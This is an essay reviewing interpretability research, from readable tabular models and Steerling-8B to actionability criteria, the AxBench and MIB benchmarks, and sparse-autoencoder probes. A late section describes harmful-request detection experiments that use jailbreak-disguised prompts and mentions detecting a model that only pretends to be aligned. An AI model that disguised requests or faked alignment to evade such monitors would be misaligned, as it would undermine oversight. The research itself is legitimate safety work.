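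*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes a different repair, adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model, so that asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. A record of intensive care might work as this feature, but doctors would not have that information when deciding whether to admit someone. They would have to use the model to predict the risk without intensive care, and the data contain few patients with asthma who went without it.

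In slides for an earlier talk, Caruana (2017) wrote that the problem lies in the data, not the learning algorithm. A readable model can still learn a harmful pattern, but an expert has a chance to find it. At the workshop, in *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data*, Caruana said that models simple enough to read appear to be as accurate as black boxes on tabular data, and that they make mistakes easier to correct and bias easier to detect. The pneumonia model supports his claims about accuracy and correction, at least where experts know enough to recognise an error.

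### What faithful reasons are worth

Rudin wants models to give faithful reasons mainly because of how people use predictions. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspected that many do not know this. Judges reading the four-line rule list could see what it leaves out. A short model also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of three-item forms.

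But a reason can be faithful to the model and still describe the world poorly, as with asthma. Equally readable models can also give different reasons for the same prediction. The CORELS list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences because of his age and sex. Rudin's paper also includes a points-based score for reoffending that ignores sex. It gives him one point for his age and a 50% risk, the same as a 19-year-old woman with no record. CORELS predicts arrest within two years and the score within three, so the two are not directly comparable, but a defendant could fairly ask why one model's reason should count and not the other's.

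Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. She acknowledges that others disagree, and cites *Interpretable machine learning* as an example.

Complete explanations can also be too long to use. The readmission model has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues had no room to print them all, so their paper shows the six that added most to the risk of each of three example patients. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days. The six largest terms, four of which counted earlier hospital stays, added about 1.5 points, but the patient's total was almost 5 points above the baseline, so smaller terms made up more than two-thirds of the difference. The model is still readable in that anyone can look up any term, but few doctors would read them all.

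Rudin proposed that no one should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Both proposals use the readable model as a baseline, much as mechanistic researchers use fine-tuning. Under either proposal, it is unclear what a hospital should do when the black box is clearly better, as it was on the first pneumonia dataset. The researchers on that project gave up some accuracy for a model they could check, and it is hard to say how many patients that choice helped or harmed.

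### From tables to language

The case for equal accuracy is much weaker for language models. Rudin wrote that the choice of algorithm does matter for images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels or sound. Text is similarly difficult, since a model predicting the next word has no table of 46 meaningful columns to work from. The theory about noise adds little support, because Boner and colleagues worked out their results for decision trees and linear models.

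Rudin thought that networks could still be partly readable. Her example was an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network her colleagues built it from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can read only the last step. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), an interview AIhub published that August, she still argued that black boxes are unnecessary.

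Tong Wang of Yale used the word "interpretable" more loosely in his talk, *Using Advanced LLMs to Enhance Smaller LLMs*. He wanted to improve a small language model that a company could run itself as a customer service agent. The usual approach is to train the small model on a large model's answers. In Wang's method, the large model generates scenarios and then writes strategies for handling them, and the small model gets these strategies in its prompt. According to his abstract, this improved performance, the strategies worked with other models, and people could check them for potential harm.

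But those people would be reading the instructions given to the small model, not its computation. The method needs no access to either model's internals, so an auditor would not know whether the small model follows a strategy for the reason written in the strategy. By Rudin's standard, both models are still black boxes.

The panel included researchers from both ends of the organisers' spectrum. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024) lists Rudin and Caruana alongside David Bau and Victor Veitch, with Kamalika Chaudhuri as moderator, but doesn't record what they said. Bau had co-written the paper that introduced ROME, and Veitch would soon publish evidence that successful edits reveal little about where a model stores information. In the afternoon, Neel Nanda assessed the evidence for sparse autoencoders.

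### Building readable language models

The most ambitious attempt since the workshop is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it with readable concepts from the start. They first built a library of over 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. They then inserted a layer of these concepts just before the model's final step, so that the score for every possible next word is an exact sum:

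score of a word = sum of the contributions of the concepts + residual

The residual is the part of a score that the concepts do not account for. If the score of 3.0 for "penalty" consists of 1.8 from football, 0.5 from law and a residual of 0.7, removing football lowers the score to exactly 1.2. A developer can predict this without running the model again, which is not possible with an ordinary steering vector.

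Steerling's training also addresses Mueller's concern that interventions can push a network into states it never normally reaches. A user measures how much an input word matters by replacing it with a mask and seeing how the score changes. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to fill in masked words, so a missing word is a normal input for it.

The sum has the same form as an additive model, but a doctor can check a patient's age, whereas the strength of "football" in a passage comes out of a large network that nobody can read. Madsen and colleagues write that they do not claim the whole model is understandable. They also warn that a concept can carry more than its label suggests. If one labelled "sports" contained hidden information about gender, the explanation would mislead even though the arithmetic was right. Only Steerling's final step is therefore interpretable by design in the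 strict sense.

Madsen and colleagues tested how the concept layer affects performance by training models of many sizes, with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly, that this reduction did not grow with scale, and that larger models scored better on their measures of interpretability. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some or all of that gap could come from the difference in computing power rather than from the interpretable design. The comparisons with and without concepts are better evidence of the design's effect, though the team that built the model also ran them.

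Interpretable designs add proportionally far fewer parameters to larger models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several small language models with the same underlying network. The plain version has 4.21 million parameters, and the interpretable versions have 17% to 132% more. The version based on Steerling's design has 44% more. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

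## Actionability as the test of a finding

The asthma rule from the pneumonia project was useful because it changed a decision. After reading it, the researchers worried about what else the neural network might have learned and decided not to use the network on patients. The organisers of the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability wanted to judge findings about models in roughly this way, by what people do differently after learning about them.

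### The 2025 call for papers

In their call, the organisers of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) listed six areas of interest:

- Applying findings to problems such as bias and hallucination (confident false statements), and to fields such as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity.
- Comparing interpretability methods with alternatives such as fine-tuning and prompting.
- Designing new architectures or training methods on the basis of findings.
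- Extending interpretability from single decisions to longer processes, such as chains of reasoning and conversations.
- Building realistic benchmarks that measure the effect of findings in practice, especially on large models and products in use.
- Discussing whether actionable interpretability is feasible, and whether actionability should be a goal at all.

The 2024 mechanistic workshop had made applications one suggested topic out of six, and here they run through most of the list.

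Authors could submit new work of up to eight pages. Reviewers judged it without knowing who had written it, and authors could not reply to the reviews. Authors could also submit papers already accepted to ICML's main conference, which reviewers checked only for relevance to the workshop.

The call for papers did not define "actionable", so reviewers had to rely on their own idea of it. Orgad and colleagues defined the term in 2026.

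### Concreteness and validation

Under their definition, interpretability research counts as actionable when its insights into an AI model shape actions that serve some goal besides interpretability itself. Insights include findings about how a model represents its input, explanations of its mechanisms, and methods that clarify its behaviour. Actions are decisions that people make in response to those insights and that "would not have been taken otherwise". If a researcher uses a circuit to plan the next experiment on the same circuit, that decision does not count because its objective is still interpretability.

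Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree and rate it on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful.

In the restaurant network, h₂ has no effect on the score. Saying that this "could make recommendations more efficient" is vague. Proposing to delete h₂, so that the network computes one intermediate number instead of two, is concrete but untested. A researcher could validate the proposal by running all eight kinds of review through the smaller network and checking that the verdicts stay the same. If they do, a developer who wants to reduce computation has a reason to delete h₂, though one who is content with the network can still ignore the finding.

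Three of the published examples that Orgad and colleagues discuss fall in different places:

| Paper | Concreteness | Validation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* | Low | Low | It describes MLP layers as lookup tables but recommends no action |
| King, Pettersen and colleagues (2025), on sparse autoencoders in geophysical models | High | Low | Scientists could inspect a model's features before trusting its predictions, but the benefit is untested |
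| Meng and colleagues, on ROME | High | High | A formula gives the exact change to the weights, and the experiments cover thousands of facts |

Validating the action in the second row would require showing that scientists who inspect the features are better at telling which predictions to rely on. In Orgad and colleagues' diagram of the two dimensions, the remaining corner, high validation with low concreteness, is empty, presumably because an action has to be specified before anyone can test it.

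A high rating for validation applies only to the conditions tested. ROME did well when Meng and colleagues tested it one edit at a time, but it failed almost completely after 1,000 consecutive edits in the WISE experiments. A developer who needs to correct a thousand facts should therefore rate the same paper lower than one who needs to correct a single fact.

### Who acts on a finding

Orgad and colleagues sort actions by what they affect. Some actions, such as steering, editing, and changing the training data or the input, change a model's outputs. Agia and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each demonstration in a robot's training data helped or harmed it. With only 33% of the original data, they matched or beat the best earlier results. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) noticed that language models pay more attention to relevant documents even when the models fail to use those documents,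 so they reordered the documents by attention before the model answered. Orgad and colleagues would test such methods against prompting and fine-tuning, and check that they work on other models and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

Other actions concern deployment and use. The model stays unchanged, and people decide when to trust it, override it or pass a question to someone else. One example is a dashboard that shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user. Participants in user studies valued it because it helped them notice biased behaviour. The main test for this kind of action is whether people do their own work better with the explanation, which requires experiments on people. The explanations must also be understandable, and stable enough that a small change in the input does not produce a different explanation.

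One of the examples in this group doesn't support the case for interpretability. Orgad and colleagues cite a system that used uncertainty estimates to choose which model should answer each question, cutting costs by up to 98% while matching GPT-4. They acknowledge in their appendix that the system used a separate scoring function and did not directly use any interpretability technique. The example shows that sending questions to different models can save money, but not that looking inside a model helps to choose between them.

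The remaining actions shape future practice. Designers may build the next model differently, regulators may set different rules, and experts may learn from a model that is better than they are. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. For regulation, Orgad and colleagues would ask whether a method lets an authority do something it could not feasibly do before, such as a safety audit that costs less than pausing a product. They concede that how to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent remains largely unsolved.

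They advise researchers to say whom a finding is for and list five audiences. The table's last column applies their list to the restaurant network, whose activations are (0, 0) both for a review with all three kinds of word and for a review with none.

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need | In the restaurant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Select training data; strengthen or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour | Add a third intermediate number, so that the two reviews differ |
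| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of errors | Send every review with activations (0, 0) to a person |
| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations in the terms of their field | Ask whether slow service should cost as much as a high price |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A simple reason in everyday language | Override the verdict if they don't mind waiting |
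| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system | Make the site disclose which complaints it treats as equal |

Finally, they give researchers a checklist:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and measure its effects.
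5. Test in realistic settings, with large models and data that are not synthetic.
6. Judge the result by whether it beats standard baselines, works in other settings, leaves other abilities intact and gives its audience a useful explanation.

The checklist is stricter than the definition. A finding that guides a decision meets the definition, but it fails the checklist's last step unless it leads to a better result than prompting would have. Orgad and colleagues lean towards the stricter version when they discuss evaluation, equating actionability with the advantage gained over simpler methods.

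### Hard cases for the definition

Some findings become useful only years later. Research in 2021 and 2022 described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. According to Orgad and colleagues, this work directly influenced Mamba, a new type of language model formally published in 2024. Similarly, ROME built on the lookup-table description of MLP layers a year after it appeared. The 2021 paper is actionable under a literal reading of the definition, because its insights informed actions, but it rates low on the two dimensions because it recommended nothing itself.

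The definition therefore works best in hindsight, but reviewers have to judge a paper when it arrives. If they go by the two dimensions, they will turn away some findings that later prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this, writing that exploratory work is imperative and that they do not expect every paper to lead to action at once. Their position is compatible with David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research.

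A method can also work for reasons its inventors misunderstood. Causal tracing guided Meng and colleagues to an editing method that worked, so it was actionable, even though Hase and colleagues later found that it gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

Successfully acting on a finding provides some evidence that it reflects how the model really behaves and is not an artefact of the analysis, because many wrong explanations would lead to actions that fail. Orgad and colleagues use this as an argument for actionability, but the evidence can be weak. Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful by editing attention heads chosen at random, so making it more truthful by editing the heads picked out by probing was poor evidence that those heads were special.

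One of Orgad and colleagues' own criteria, specificity, would reveal this problem because it requires the identified component to explain the behaviour better than the alternatives do. The probe-selected heads would mostly fail this test, even though editing them worked. A developer who only needs a more truthful model may not care, but a researcher who designs the next method around those heads probably should.

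The clause about decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise" is the most problematic. But the pneumonia project fits it well, because the researchers might well have used the more accurate network if they had not seen the asthma rule.

In other cases, the result of the test depends on how the decision is described. Suppose a developer makes a chatbot politer by adding a steering vector at layer 15. If the decision was to make the chatbot politer, the developer would have made it anyway and used prompting. If the decision was to add that vector at that layer, nobody could have made it without the research. Nearly every method passes when the decision is described narrowly, but very few pass when it is described broadly. Comparing results with a baseline avoids this problem because nobody has to guess what the developer would have done. Orgad and colleagues note that prompting and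 fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do.

Taken strictly, the clause also excludes reassuring results. Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude is among the examples with high concreteness and high validation. If such an audit found nothing alarming and the company released the model as planned, the audit would not have led to any action. But people value a fire inspection even when the building passes. A better clause would count a finding if a different result would have led to a different decision. An audit would then count if it could stop a release, but not if the company would ignore it.

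### The older meaning of "actionable"

Before 2025, researchers on explanation already used "actionable" in a narrower sense. In algorithmic recourse, an explanation is actionable if it shows a person what to change to get a different decision next time. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan.

We can get this kind of advice from the restaurant network too. A restaurant whose review praises the food but complains about the service and the price scores 0, so the site doesn't recommend it. If the owner fixed either problem, a review with only the other complaint would score 1, and the site would recommend the restaurant.

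In recourse, the model stays fixed and the person has to change, whereas Orgad and colleagues also want findings that lead people to change the model. The same explanation can be actionable in one sense but not the other. Learning that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death gave the pneumonia researchers a good reason to distrust a model, but it is useless as advice to a patient.

The two meanings overlap, however. When an explanation leads an applicant to decide to earn more, that decision serves a goal outside interpretability, so recourse also meets the newer definition. ICML's programme for the workshop includes a poster on algorithmic recourse.

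### Evidence that findings go unused

One piece of evidence Orgad and colleagues give for their diagnosis is that 21.8% of submissions to the 2025 workshop were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

The figure depends heavily on how many reviewers read each paper. If each paper had three independent reviewers, an 8% chance of an objection from each would be enough to produce it. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability lists accepted posters with numbers up to 160. If the organisers numbered submissions as they arrived, the figure represents at least about 35 papers.

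The figure can't show that the other 78.2% were actionable, because a reviewer who didn't raise the point may have had no complaint or may not have thought about it. Reviewers also had no common definition of actionability, and authors could not reply. Most importantly, the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the field, because these papers were submitted to a workshop on this theme. Interpretability papers elsewhere would probably do worse by the same standard, but nobody has counted.

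The other piece of evidence is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a study of how interpretability research has influenced natural language processing (NLP). It covers 185,384 papers, including all those from the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. The study also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

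Orgad and colleagues cite this study as showing that interpretability's influence is mainly conceptual, and that in most citations it is not credited with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues, who wrote the study, were more positive. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation, and most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers and helped to organise the workshop, so the difference is more one of emphasis than of disagreement between two groups.

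The less favourable reading has some support. The database behind the study labels each citation as background, method or comparison of results, and researchers cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background. Of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Most respondents thought progress in the field would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a unified picture, and the next most common complaints were about usefulness, improvements to models and actionability.

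But a paper cited only as "background" may still have had a practical effect, because a designer may take a central idea from it and cite it only in the introduction. Mosbach and colleagues also looked at papers on other subjects that the database marked as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of them proposed new methods, and Mosbach and colleagues present these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not improve models.

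That result depends on a broad definition of interpretability, which covers any paper that tries to deepen understanding of how NLP systems behave. Some of the influential papers introduced datasets for measuring stereotypes, which other researchers used to design methods for reducing bias. Such a dataset can be useful without explaining anything inside a model, so its influence is weak evidence that circuits or probes are useful.

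The study also provides little evidence about recent mechanistic work, because it started from two NLP conferences and many mechanistic papers appear at machine-learning conferences or as blog posts. Mosbach and colleagues say that the effect of current interpretability research will become clear only later. Doctoral students made up 41.3% of their survey respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner rather than a researcher. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about whether engineers act on findings when they build products.

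### Doctors and other experts

Two invited talks at the workshop dealt with people who might act on an explanation without caring about interpretability itself. In *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?*, Byron Wallace warned that language models could worsen existing biases in care and rely on misleading correlations. He thought it unclear how far mechanistic methods could offer actionable insights on realistic medical tasks.

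According to Orgad and colleagues, work by Hiba Ahsan, Wallace and colleagues (2025) suggests that activation patching may reveal when a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details in a clinical prediction. This would clearly be relevant to doctors, but a doctor who learns only that a model uses a patient's age or race still doesn't know whether to override it, because the model may be right to use some of these details. In the pneumonia model, for example, being over 85 raised the predicted risk of death for good reason.

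A hospital can also detect the problem more simply, by changing the patient's race in the notes, leaving everything else the same and comparing the answers. This needs no access to the model's activations, which a hospital that rents a commercial model usually won't have. Patching may add something if it shows a developer where to intervene to reduce the bias with fewer side effects than fine-tuning. Detecting bias by patching is therefore fairly concrete for a developer but vague for a doctor. To validate it for doctors, researchers would have to show that doctors make better decisions with it, and Orgad and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

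In spring 2026 Wallace taught a seminar at Northeastern University called Actionable Interpretability, which moved from mechanistic methods to studies of how people use explanations. One session covered cautionary results from such studies, and the next covered more optimistic ones.

In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Eric Wong asked why, after years of research, experts in other fields have made little use of model explanations. He answered that they don't know what to do with the explanations, because the exact meaning is often unclear and does not match how the experts think. He proposed explanations with mathematical guarantees, and benchmarks that measure how well explanations agree with expert knowledge.

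Orgad and colleagues describe one kind of guarantee, a stability certificate, which specifies how much a prediction would change if someone altered the features in the explanation. The restaurant network allows a simple version. Suppose the site explains a recommendation by saying that the review praises the food. A diner can't tell from this how easily the recommendation could have changed. The review still scores 1 with one complaint added but scores 0 with both, so the site could guarantee that its recommendation survives any one complaint but not two. A diner could then rely on the recommendation if they suspect that the reviewer left out one problem, but not if they suspect two.

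This explanation is precise and stable, and it points to a decision, but it doesn't show whether the network's assessments of restaurants are any good. Its guarantee can hold even for a bad model.

Wong's other proposal covers some of that gap. The benchmarks in Orgad and colleagues' appendix check whether explanations correspond to concepts that experts already use, such as known structures in the universe or the SOFA score, which doctors use to rate organ failure. Explanations in these terms are easier to act on, but agreement with experts can be the wrong thing to reward. The asthma rule used a familiar medical term, but it was useful because it contradicted what doctors believed. A benchmark should therefore give credit for familiar concepts without requiring familiar conclusions. AlphaZero's chess concepts would fail even this weaker requirement, because they were new to the grandmasters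 who learned them.

### The second workshop

The organisers' stated aim for 2026 has barely changed. On the website of the second Actionable Interpretability workshop, they ask for contributions that go beyond theory and show concrete improvements in alignment, robustness and practical applications. They also want to discuss why it is hard to turn research into practical effects.

The venue has changed more, from ICML, which covers all of machine learning, to the Conference on Language Modeling, which covers language models. The 2025 posters included work on estimating the effects of medical treatments, making predictions from incomplete records and turning brain recordings into images. Papers like these fit less obviously at the new venue, so the second workshop may draw fewer researchers who work with doctors and scientists and more who work on chatbots.

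Authors and reviewers can also now consult a published definition and checklist, though some may find them too strict. If the organisers count objections again and reviewers apply the same standard, the new figure will be easier to interpret than the 21.8%.

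## Downstream usefulness measured against simpler methods

The checklist that Orgad and colleagues published ends by asking whether a method beats standard baselines, which is a stricter test than actionability. To apply it, researchers need a **downstream task**, one that matters apart from interpretability. In their 2025 report on sparse autoencoders, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this as a task that "can be described without making any reference to interpretability". The quantity of interest is then

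gain = method's score − score of the best simple alternative

where both have had a similar amount of data and tuning.

A method can do well against its rivals and still have a negative gain. Suppose a travel company wants its chatbot to mention the weather in every reply. A judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for mentioning the weather (a), for following the user's instruction (b) and for fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any score is zero. The scores in this table are invented.

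| Method | Weather | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Steering vector, strong | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Steering vector, mild | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| New steering method | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Prompt: "Always mention the weather" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The new method scores 0.5 higher than the best existing steering vector, so a paper that compared only steering methods could present it as the state of the art. But the prompt scores 2.0, which makes the new method's gain −0.5. The harmonic mean also matters, because an ordinary average would give the strong vector 1.33, more than the mild one, even though the strong vector's reply ignored what the user asked.

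A method that is only as accurate as the alternative may still be worth using if it costs less, needs fewer labelled examples or works where the alternative isn't available.

### Steering and detection on AxBench

The scoring rule in that example comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They built their benchmark partly in response to complaints, including the one that Pres and colleagues had made at MINT, that researchers had evaluated steering on a small scale. It covers two chat models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and with 9 billion weights, at two layers each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. For each concept, they took these steps:

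1. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones.
2. Each method used these 144 examples to find a direction in the activations or to train some weights. The SAEs already had a feature with the right label.
3. In the detection test, each method scored new passages for the presence of the concept. Some of the passages used a related word in a different sense.
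4. In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Five instructions served to choose the steering strength, and a language model judged the answers to the other five.

In the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction went before the user's request. The results are averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs, so random guessing gives 0.5.

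| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means, as in CAA | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the 144 examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

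Prompting was the best way to steer. Its win rate against SAE features was 94.5%, comparing concept by concept and counting ties as half. ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering, was the only steering method to come close to prompting or fine-tuning.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. As with the probe for slow service in the restaurant network, a direction that separates two groups of texts does not necessarily change the model's behaviour.

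The SAE results suggest that poor labels caused much of the problem in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed but was mislabeled. But steering did not improve. They acknowledged that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that SAEs might do better with better labels.

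The detection test is also weaker evidence that model internals are useful than it looks, because counting words did nearly as well as the best probes. Wu and colleagues pointed out that word counts exploit regularities in text written by language models. Concepts might be harder to detect in text written by people, and the methods could rank differently.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up the point about labels in *Steering LLMs?*, which they called a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A feature got the tag "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in baseball posts and on few words elsewhere. They then discarded features with little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma 2 9B, these features steered nearly as well as low-rank fine-tuning did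 on AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

This shows that some SAE features steer well, which the AxBench average had hidden. It does not show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a developer might want, because the method starts from the best matches and takes whatever concepts they represent. The method also needs labels, so it loses the SAE's advantage of working without them. A developer who has labelled posts about baseball could train a steering method on them directly.

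### MIB and the comparison among interpretability methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a different kind of benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It was a poster at the Actionable Interpretability workshop, and four of the workshop's seven organisers, Haklay, Orgad, Reusch and Wiegreffe, are among the paper's 23 authors. The tasks are completing sentences with the right name (as in the indirect-object example), two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

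One half of MIB scores methods for finding circuits. It defines faithfulness as

f = (circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) / (full model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

where the margin is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered input. In the empty circuit, every component has its activations replaced. If the margins are 2 for the circuit, 3 for the full model and −1 for the empty circuit, f is 3/4. Mueller and colleagues computed f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and averaged the distance from 1. Random circuits in Llama scored about 0.74, where 0 is perfect. The best methods scored 0.01 or less on names and arithmetic, 0.11 on easy science questions and 0.18 on hard ones.

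The other half scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, using the interchange interventions described earlier. For example, a model may carry a one when it adds 17 and 25, but not when it adds 30 and 47. If researchers have found the activations that represent the carried digit, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of such predictions that were correct in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

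| Units that researchers swap | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the purpose (distributed alignment search) | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected raw activations | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| All activations at that point | 46 | 53 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that distributed alignment search came out ahead, because it trains its directions on the hypothesis under test. The comparison between SAE features and raw activations is more informative, because the same procedure selected both, and the SAE features gave worse results. The low scores for the carried digit may mean that the models don't add in this way, or that they store the digit in a form that these methods cannot isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods allowing for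 non-linear structure did much better in a later competition.

MIB provides an agreed score for reverse engineering. In the travel company's table, it would be the comparison between the new steering method and the older ones, without the prompt. Mueller and colleagues said they wanted to learn which methods locate mechanisms best "regardless of downstream application". Better localisation may lead to better editing or monitoring, but researchers would have to show that separately, given what Hase and colleagues found about causal tracing.

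### Sparse autoencoders as detectors of harmful intent

SAEs did poorly on both benchmarks, and some of the researchers who had worked hardest on them were already asking whether they were useful. At the Interpretable AI workshop in December 2024, Nanda (2024) set out in *Sparse Autoencoders* to assess what researchers had learned about SAEs over the past year, the biggest problems with them and the next steps. Nanda later said that his team had spent most of that year trying to raise scores for how well SAEs could reconstruct a model in an interpretable way, without knowing whether this helped.

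Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, reasoned that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) will one day help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, particularly ones unlike those in the training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because an ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, including ones that happen to go with harmful requests in one dataset. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn such coincidental patterns.

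The experiment used layer 20 of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 chat model:

1. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests came inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play. Some harmless prompts only looked harmful, because they asked the model to count the words in a harmful text.
2. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the activations, and other probes on between one and 50 SAE features.
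3. They tested all the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

The ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature separated even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, although Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

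Some of the loss occurs when the SAE reconstructs the activations. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations. On familiar prompts it scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar ones it scored 0.048 lower. A reconstruction can therefore seem nearly complete when tested on familiar prompts and still lack information that matters for unfamiliar ones.

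The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before running the experiment. Removing them also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed. But another group found such flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

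Other work from this period reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that earlier encouraging studies each examined a single example and compared it with baselines of uneven quality. In its own experiments on many datasets, SAE probes sometimes performed best on an individual dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not reliably improve results. Smith and colleagues listed a few exceptions. A study of biological misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs, and SAE features had worked well for stopping a model from writing one kind of computer code and for removing concepts from image generators. They considered most of the successes with clear baselines somewhat niche or contrived.

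An experiment by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) suggests one reason for the disappointing results. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data made from chosen features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may differ from this data, but the result makes it harder to assume that an SAE's dictionary is close to complete.

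### What a lost comparison shows

Sam Marks, who later sat on the panel at the Actionable Interpretability workshop, objected to part of this reasoning. Even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better to unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. A fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones.

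Smith and colleagues partly agreed. They wrote that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat simpler methods, and that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They gave SAE research a lower priority not because of any single result, but because several attempts had failed and successes were hard to find. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though it applies to SAEs as they were in 2025 and leaves open how useful SAEs are for exploring data.

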